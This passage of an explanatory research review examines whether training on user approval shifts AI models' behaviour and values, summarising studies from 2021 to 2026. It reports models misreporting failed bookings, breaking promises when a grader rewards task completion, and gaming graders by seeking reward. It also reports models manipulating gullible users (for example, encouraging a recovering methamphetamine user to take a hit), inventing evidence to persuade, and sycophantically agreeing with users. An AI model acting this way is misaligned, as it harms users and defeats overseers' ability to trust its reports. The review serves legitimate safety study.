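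The experiment covered only one round of training per version, so it can't show whether the effects would grow over many rounds. Later rounds might correct some of them, since people who are tired of farewells should stop sending hearts. Han and colleagues also didn't measure whether the model agreed with users more often, which is distinct from having a warmer tone.

Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to help decide which future versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts received in live tests. Approval could then influence Meta's chatbot through both training and the choice of versions, as it did at OpenAI.

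### A chatbot that adapts without retraining

Many chatbot products keep notes about each user, and these notes can make a chatbot agree with that user more even if its weights never change. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such notes in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

The researchers had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent an average of 90 messages. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers,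 and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
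| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about 75% of cases, up from about 30% without one. The profile may not be the only cause, because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length, with no personal information, also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The researchers built the simple memory system themselves, so commercial systems may behave differently.

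When explaining policies, by contrast, two of the models didn't move closer to a student's views just because they had the student's history. Their explanations moved closer only when the model could work out what those views were, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Deleting the profile would bring back the old answers, so this isn't value drift. The students' approval didn't cause the change either, since nobody trained or adjusted the models on their reactions. But a user whose chatbot has been collecting notes for a year might not be able to tell the effect from value drift. Jain and colleagues expect mirroring to grow over longer periods, although they didn't compare the first week with the second. A developer who tests a model only in fresh conversations would miss the effect.

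Memory can also store the results of feedback. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that learn by keeping notes, based on a verdict after each task. Sometimes the verdict is only whether the outcome was right. The verdicts in the experiments were always accurate, but in a real business the equivalent might be a customer confirming that a problem is solved. If customers confirm more readily when an agent gives them what they asked for, its notes could gradually favour giving in to customers. The weights would not change, so someone would have to inspect the notes to find the drift.

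### Newer systems

Many companies already collect the feedback they would need to copy Cursor. *Position* cites recommendation systems that record engagement and coding assistants that measure how often people accept suggestions. Cursor's cycle remains the best-documented commercial case of a language model that learns continually from live reactions, but the method is spreading through research and open-source software.

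RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* reproduces the Tab cycle with a modified open-source coding plug-in. The plug-in reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who is interrupted before responding is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Training uses these reports directly as the reward, without a reward model.

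*CLaaS* (2026) offers continual learning as a service. The system collects an agent's live interactions and updates the model in the background while the application keeps sending requests as usual. The model behind an application can therefore change without its developer doing anything.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training small assistants that people run themselves. Because a user reacts to only one attempt at each task, the assistant has little chance to discover a better approach. With this method, the assistant makes further attempts in an isolated copy of the task and scores them itself, using the user's one reaction as a guide. The method improved two small models, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks and kept their general abilities. But because it turns one reaction into several training examples,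 a mistaken reaction could also have more influence. Such an assistant may have an audience of one and no company to test each new checkpoint before that person uses it.

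## Experiments that reward people and models for pleasing an audience

Companies rarely publish enough about their products for outsiders to separate the effect of approval from other changes. Meta's test with hearts was an exception. In an experiment, researchers can choose the audience, decide what it rewards and compare behaviour before and after. They have done this with both people and language models.

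### Likes and outrage on Twitter

Social media shows people a count of approval for each thing they write, much like the thumbs ratings a chatbot's developer receives. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether these counts teach people to express more moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

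The researchers trained a program to recognise outrage, using 26,000 tweets that people had labelled. It matched those labels 75% of the time, and its labels matched those of expert raters about as well as the raters' labels matched one another's. The researchers then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the other half about an airline that forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked plane.

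When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. This estimate controls for how often the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed over the previous week and how popular their other tweets were.

Brady and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over time. But their estimate links one day's likes to the next day's tweets, so it doesn't show a lasting trend. Likes also had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, so users may adjust early and then settle instead of drifting steadily for years.

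Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than users with similar views in milder ones, and likes affected them less. They may have learned from their feeds what was normal there, or people prone to outrage may have sought out extreme networks.

Two experiments, with 120 people each, removed this ambiguity by assigning participants to a network at random. Participants read 12 tweets from their network, of which either three-quarters or none expressed outrage. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same subject, trying to collect as many likes as possible for a potential cash bonus.

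In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes than neutral ones in both groups. People who had read the calm feed initially favoured neutral tweets by about 1.7 to 1, but their odds of choosing outrage grew by about 10% with each choice. People who had read the outraged feed chose outrage by about five to one from the start, and their odds grew by 4% with each choice. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned the calm group more likes, and that group learned to choose them.

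These studies measured what people expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Brady and colleagues say they couldn't measure the emotion itself, and participants who knew their task was to win likes could pick outraged tweets without feeling outraged. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had felt when they wrote their tweets, and found that readers consistently overestimated their outrage.

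Feelings may also change. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, people reported about 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they used Twitter than when they didn't. But Twitter also shows people things that make them angry, so the increase may have had nothing to do with likes, and a passing feeling isn't a change in values. There is good evidence that approval changes what people post, but these studies don't show that it changes their convictions.

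### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models to win over an audience. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have about eight billion weights each. They wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

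GPT-4o-mini played the audience by taking on 20 personas. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and has to get back to her aunt and uncle. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions, and each persona commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways:

- **Choices only:** the model learned to produce the version that most personas preferred, including the reasoning it had written beforehand.
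- **Choices and comments:** the model also learned to predict what the personas said about the two versions.

El and Zou trained each model for one pass through the data, then compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 1,024 new items. The highest win rate was 57.5%, for Qwen's posts after training on choices and comments, where 50% would be a tie.

El and Zou looked for side effects by asking GPT-4o five questions about the new answers. The table shows the percentage of answers with each problem.

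| Problem | Model | Before training | Choices only | Choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
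| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, so more than 95% still contained none.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether an answer included figures that weren't in the source. One trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which the check would rightly catch. But the check would also count a harmless extra number and miss a false claim that contained no numbers. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which many people would consider ordinary campaign language.

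With Llama, disinformation fell instead, from about 80 posts to 57, even though the simulated audience liked the trained model's posts slightly more. This could be another case of trait hitchhiking, since invented figures may have been more common in the posts Qwen's audience preferred and less common in those Llama's audience preferred.

Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea of a bargain either, because Qwen became slightly less honest and gained almost nothing. After Qwen was trained on choices only, misrepresentation in its pitches rose by 57%, but they won just 50.1% of contests. The 57% is uncertain because the count rose only from about 9 pitches to 15, and when GPT-4o judged the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged between 7 and 11 of them.

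Some of the headline comparisons are misleading because they pair results from different models or training methods. El and Zou set a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that Llama won 56.3% of contests after training on choices only, while the second comes from training on both choices and comments. For elections, they set Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. When the figures are matched by model and training method, every increase remains, but several are smaller.

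El and Zou also repeated the experiment with personas described by demographic profiles instead of biographies. With the biographical audience, 18 of the 20 measured rates rose after training. With the demographic audience, only 13 rose, although the models generally gained more approval from it. Misrepresentation and populism still rose in every case, but disinformation in speeches was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. This suggests that deception does not simply increase with approval.

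### Learning from simulated thumbs

One pass of training can't show whether a problem keeps growing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, another language model played users who talked to the model and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, labelled thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, labelled thumbs-down, and used the updated version in the next round.

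The researchers chose four settings in which users might approve of something harmful.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking tickets | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
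| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful.

### How the model treated users who could be swayed

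Most people who ask for help with an addiction don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users approved of harmful encouragement. The model could read notes about each user, which implied that the approving users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

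In a similar run, where 10% of users could be swayed, the trained model told a man three days off methamphetamine that he needed a small hit to get through the week. When the researchers changed only the description of his character, the model praised his progress and discussed other ways to cope with exhaustion.

A simple formula shows why such a small group can matter. If *q* is the chance that a particular user will approve of harmful encouragement,

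expected gain = q × approval gained if the user likes it − (1 − q) × approval lost if the user doesn't

If the possible gain and loss are equal, encouragement raises approval on average only when *q* is above 50%. If the model knows nothing about its users and 2% of them can be swayed, *q* is 2% for everyone, so encouragement lowers approval. But if the notes show who can be swayed, *q* is close to 100% for those users, and the model can gain their approval without losing anyone else's.

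The clue doesn't have to describe a weakness. In another test, half the users could be swayed, and the only clue to which ones was that they preferred red to blue. The model learned to target them faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model relied on how users responded during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and 20% of those with other users.

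This resembles North Carolina's judges, who gave longer sentences only in front of their own voters. In both cases, a test in front of the wrong audience would miss the behavior. The models often scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity after training as before, even when every user could be swayed. When only 2% of users could be swayed, the scores did not change. A harmful habit that affects one user in 50 also barely changes an average across all users.

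### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the worst conversations and left mostly borderline ones, yet the model still learned to behave harmfully. Training on many borderline examples that lean the same way can apparently teach a model behavior that the filter would have removed.

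In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that the booking had failed and that the user couldn't see the error. Travellers will eventually find out that a ticket doesn't exist, but they may never realise that a chatbot talked them out of a trip instead of reporting an error.

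### Stronger tests in 2026

It is hard to count a model's inventions if nobody has specified what it is supposed to know. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, dealt with this by using records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and stated the probability that it would convict. After three exchanges, apart from a small bonus for following the required format, the prosecutor's reward was

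juror's final probability of conviction − starting probability

This rewards persuasion rather than popularity, but the audience's reaction is still the measure of success. Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor for 100 steps. With a sceptical juror whose starting probability was 10%, the smaller of their two main models raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

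By the end of training, the model invented evidence in 73% of trials before a neutral juror and in nearly all trials before a sceptical one. The trained models also invented more claims when they tried to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutritional advice, two tasks that weren't part of their training.

Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in the juror's opinion, but the reward didn't distinguish a good argument from an effective lie. Some of the made-up claims may not have been deliberate, because training made the models worse at recognising when their claims had no basis in the evidence.

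Wei and colleagues also compared several safeguards. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped a little at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Training it to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at that task, but it kept using misaligned tactics about as often. A penalty that subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic detected by another model worked better. After 200 steps, it had reduced such tactics by more than half. The models still became more persuasive, but only by about a quarter.

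Combining the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion worked best. But the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion and, like the filter in the booking experiment, could miss subtler tactics.

By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, another 2026 paper, reports no statistically clear change in agents' behaviour after 50 steps of online reinforcement learning. The training was half as long as Wei and colleagues' and used different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that training a model where deception might be rewarded doesn't automatically make it deceptive.

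### How much carries over to real products

The judges in these experiments were mostly other language models, whose judgments may differ from people's. El and Zou checked this for one task by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. So what the model learned from simulated approval also appealed to people. But misrepresentation in this model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the test provides little evidence about whether people reward deception.

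Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to advice that wrongly took their side.

The simulated users in the booking and advice settings are less realistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Meta's live experiment is a better guide to the size of the effect in a product that also rewards helpfulness and safety. Safety violations rose much less in that experiment than harmful behaviour did in these simulations.

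The models were also far smaller than today's best commercial models. A more capable model might find more honest ways to please people, but it might also be better at identifying who can be swayed. The Gemma-2 results give no reason to think that size alone protects a model, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Qwen and Llama are almost the same size, yet disinformation rose in one model's posts and fell in the other's, so a developer can't safely assume that one model will respond as another did.

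The hardest step is extrapolating from a short experiment to years of updates. One pass of training roughly tripled the odds of disinformation in Qwen's posts. If three more passes each did the same, more than half the posts would contain disinformation. This assumes that the audience keeps rewarding it and the developer doesn't step in.

Harmful behaviour grew over repeated rounds in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but it grew quickly, under a strong reward with little opposing it. A company like Cursor makes many smaller updates, with other rewards and tests before each release. None of these experiments reproduces those conditions over hundreds of rounds. Among the participants, only the Twitter users had received feedback for years, and likes had the least effect on those who had been tweeting longest.

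## Whether models' values change, or only their answers

People in the Twitter experiments could choose outraged posts to win likes without feeling outraged. Similarly, training can change a model's answers without changing its values. If a developer rewards honesty and the model's answers become more honest, the model may have acquired a stable tendency to be honest. Or it may have learned to produce whatever is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, such as a reward model, a program or a person. The two kinds of model can give identical answers while the grader keeps rewarding honesty.

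An honest model and a reward-seeking one can be told apart when the grader changes, makes mistakes or is absent. The honest model should stay honest, while the reward-seeking one should adjust its answers, like judges whose severity changes as elections approach.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that notices it could rig the tests for its code, works out that a grader would probably catch it, and does the job properly. This model is seeking reward, even though it behaves well. A game-playing program that spins its boat in circles to collect points is cheating, but it isn't seeking reward in this sense because it has no concept of a grader.

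### What each stage of training does to a model's opinions

Bhatia and colleagues measured when a model's answers on contested topics change, which is a first step toward learning whether its values change. They trained four base models, with three to eight billion weights, on one of two sets of example answers: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by an AI. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration, as described earlier. When it was trained on Alpaca instead, its neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its support rose by 0.15.

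The training examples leaned the same way. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up these stances as a side effect.

The rise in neutrality may come from models learning to decline the question rather than to see merit in both sides. The models copy WildChat's answers, and those came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

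The researchers then trained the models on preferences with three algorithms. PPO uses a reward model and the usual penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers but still compares the model with a reference version. SimPO also learns from pairs but doesn't use a reference version. The table shows how far the average answer moved after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preferences that came from an AI judge.

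| Topic | Measure | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That seems fair for abortion, but the shift of 0.27 on climate change is more than half the size of the largest shift in the first stage. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases. If a developer repeated this kind of training many times, a consistent shift of that size could matter.

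To test the effect of stronger preferences, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, support for immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but didn't change under PPO. When the opposing answer was always preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because under DPO a model learns most from preferred answers it was already fairly likely to give. SimPO stops changing the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

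Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on the ordinary preferences, where the answers differed much less. Neither the penalty nor the lack of contrast explains that increase by itself, so the size of the effect probably depends on details of each training run.

Sun, Conmy and Engels give preference training a larger role in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, strengthened while it learned from example answers and then weakened during DPO, a form of preference training. Before running DPO, they could largely predict which values it would change, using only the model's internal activity on the preference data. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.74. These results fit Bhatia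 and colleagues' argument that preference training changes values when the preferred and rejected answers express different ones, but not the idea that learning from example answers settles a model's values permanently.

In both studies, training measurably changed the model, but neither kind of measurement shows whether a model would keep its new positions if it came to believe that its grader preferred different ones.

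### Giving two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader wants, then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

The simplest version concerns programming style. In the Python language, a programmer can often write the same operation as a for-loop or as a more compact list comprehension. The researchers trained one copy on invented articles and textbook passages in which graders reward comprehensions while users want for-loops. They trained the other copy on the reverse. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

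grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants for-loops

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the users, and should be near zero for one that follows neither.

Training two copies that both read about both styles rules out some simpler explanations. A single copy that wrote more comprehensions after training might have inferred that users wanted them too, or reading so much about comprehensions might simply have made it more likely to write them.

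The researchers could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but capable models often recognise this as a test. When they tried it with GPT-5.5, the model reasoned that the conflict between the grader's wishes and the users' was a test, and it submitted code in the style users wanted. It may have been loyal to users, or it may have guessed that the real evaluator wanted to see that style.

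To check the method, they also trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities. Averaged over three style choices and 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU regulation, the gaps changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

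Few people care which kind of loop a model writes, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then reached a point where it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

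| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so reading that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour. Perhaps it had assumed this all along. After reading that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both discussed honesty at length.

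In the right conditions, the late checkpoint almost always behaved honestly. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued keeping promises. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

In one sense, then, only the answers depend on the grader. But under the definition used here, a stable tendency to follow the grader across many tasks is a value, and this tendency grew stronger during training. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted it, so it looks like value drift, at least within a single run.

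These checkpoints had no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. Reinforcement learning for coding and similar skills mostly rewards results that software can check, so users' approval probably contributed little to the trend.

The test would need some changes for a product like Composer, which learns from its users' reactions. The user is in effect the grader, so it would make no sense to set the two against each other. It would be better to set what users reward against what the developer wants, or against what serves users in the long run.

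### The same test on Olmo

LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear, as reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published on 4 December 2026. Olmo 3 suited the test because its developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

One possible reason is that o3 met more of the conditions for becoming a reward-seeker. A model can follow a grader only if it has some idea that graders exist and what they reward. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with the amount of reinforcement learning and with a model's awareness of its own situation. As a leading commercial model, o3 may have had more of both. The variety of tasks could matter too, since following the grader can score well in many different settings. If o3's tasks were more varied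 than Olmo's, the two results would be consistent.

Olmo also starts reinforcement learning with different habits. It has already learned from example answers and preferences, whereas OpenAI gave the o3 checkpoints no safety training. An established habit of doing what the user asks could make a model less likely to develop a habit of pleasing the grader.

Olmo's reinforcement learning seems to make the model think more about being tested. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the model almost never mentioned being tested during its initial training on text. It mentioned this much more often after learning from example answers, far less after preference training, and more again after reinforcement learning. But Olmo might have learned to suspect tests without learning to care what the grader wants.

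The comparison covers only two model families, which differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The Olmo result makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it provides less evidence about whether the finding for o3 was correct.

### Training that makes good behaviour last

If training can strengthen an unwanted tendency, it might also strengthen a good one enough to resist later pressure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

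The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and gives only evidence the user can check. The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of computing. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, 5% of the training used these conversations and rewarded the traits.

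On new conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the first. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The gains also carried over between subjects. When the extra 5% covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. When the researchers left out health and science, it still improved on health tests. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised good answers to particular kinds of question.

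The model could still have learned that graders like honest, careful answers, and the graders of the 53 tests presumably like them too. A reward-seeker would then have done well on most of the tests without caring about honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn about this weakness in alignment tests.

Another experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the trait-trained model's behaviour on other tests worsened less. A pure reward-seeker should have taken the new training as a sign that graders now wanted harmful answers, and changed its behaviour to match. The trait-trained model was also less affected by prompts that urged it to behave badly, but still responded to prompts that encouraged good behaviour. They say more work is needed to explain this resistance. A good next step would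 be to give two copies of their model opposite beliefs about the grader.

They also looked for signs that general tendencies underlie a model's behaviour. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, more than the 15–21% expected by chance. So there does seem to be a general tendency that could be strengthened, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a model that is reliable in one respect can be unreliable in another.

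None of this shows that a small set of good examples would withstand years of training on users' approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, even a large share of ordinary safety data did little to stop a model from manipulating users when manipulation was directly rewarded with a thumbs-up. Jagadeesh and colleagues' test was much easier, because they mixed their conversations into ordinary training that was not designed to reward harm.

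### Following released models over time

Outsiders usually can't access a model's checkpoints, but they can ask a commercial model the same questions at different times. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested GPT-4 on 1,506 opinion questions in March and June 2023. The model answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, it gave a view in March, but in June it replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. These refusals don't reveal whether its underlying opinions changed.

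GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the researchers also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change. The 27% doesn't show whether the answers shifted in a consistent direction.

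Some of their other results, shown below as percentages, are a warning against taking a changed score at face value.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Same questions, with a prompt designed to defeat safeguards | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Code that worked exactly as written | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
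| Code that worked once extra text was removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The June version of GPT-4 seemed far worse at programming than the earlier version because it had started adding formatting marks around its code, which made the automatic checker reject it. With the marks removed, its performance had improved. Counts of opinions or refusals can mislead in the same way if a model's manner changes but its values don't.

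A more recent case involves a single model name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a language model playing the user, starting from one of 14 opening prompts. They counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

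Researchers tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" through OpenAI's API in early October 2025, using the same opening prompts as a test in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, after weighting for strength. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which suggests that the testing method didn't cause the change.

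The word "latest" in the name means OpenAI can switch the name to a new version. Seven weeks is also a short time for slow drift, and OpenAI was working that autumn on how GPT-5 responds to people in distress, so a deliberate revision seems at least as likely as drift. A change in behaviour also wouldn't prove that the weights had changed. GPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the developer interface as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The instructions and filters around a model can apparently have an effect that large.

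Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, gave the same trust tests to three successive generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than the researchers would have expected without drift. But their main measure doesn't distinguish direction, so a model that got worse and then better would count as having drifted twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Naser (2026) traced moral values across released editions of 14 models.

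Kaplan objects that Chen, Naser and Kirgis each fail to state how small a change their studies could have detected. This matters more for slow drift, where each step may be tiny, than for a reversal as large as GPT-5's. Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can keep a shift from showing in its answers, so some changes may have gone unnoticed.

### Why these studies can't blame users' approval

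Users' reactions are only one of many things that can change between two versions of a model. The developer may also alter the example answers, the safety training, the rewards for correct work, the system prompt or the filters. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outsiders couldn't tell when or how OpenAI updated its models, let alone which of these had changed.

Some of the results would be hard to explain if approval were the main cause. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March, while GPT-3.5 answered more. Both models served ChatGPT's users, so those users' shared preferences wouldn't explain why the models moved in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 stronger safeguards, which would make its change intentional. OpenAI's more recent models, from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, also scored progressively better on Jagadeesh and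 colleagues' traits. Users may have welcomed that, but OpenAI was trying to improve many of the same things anyway.

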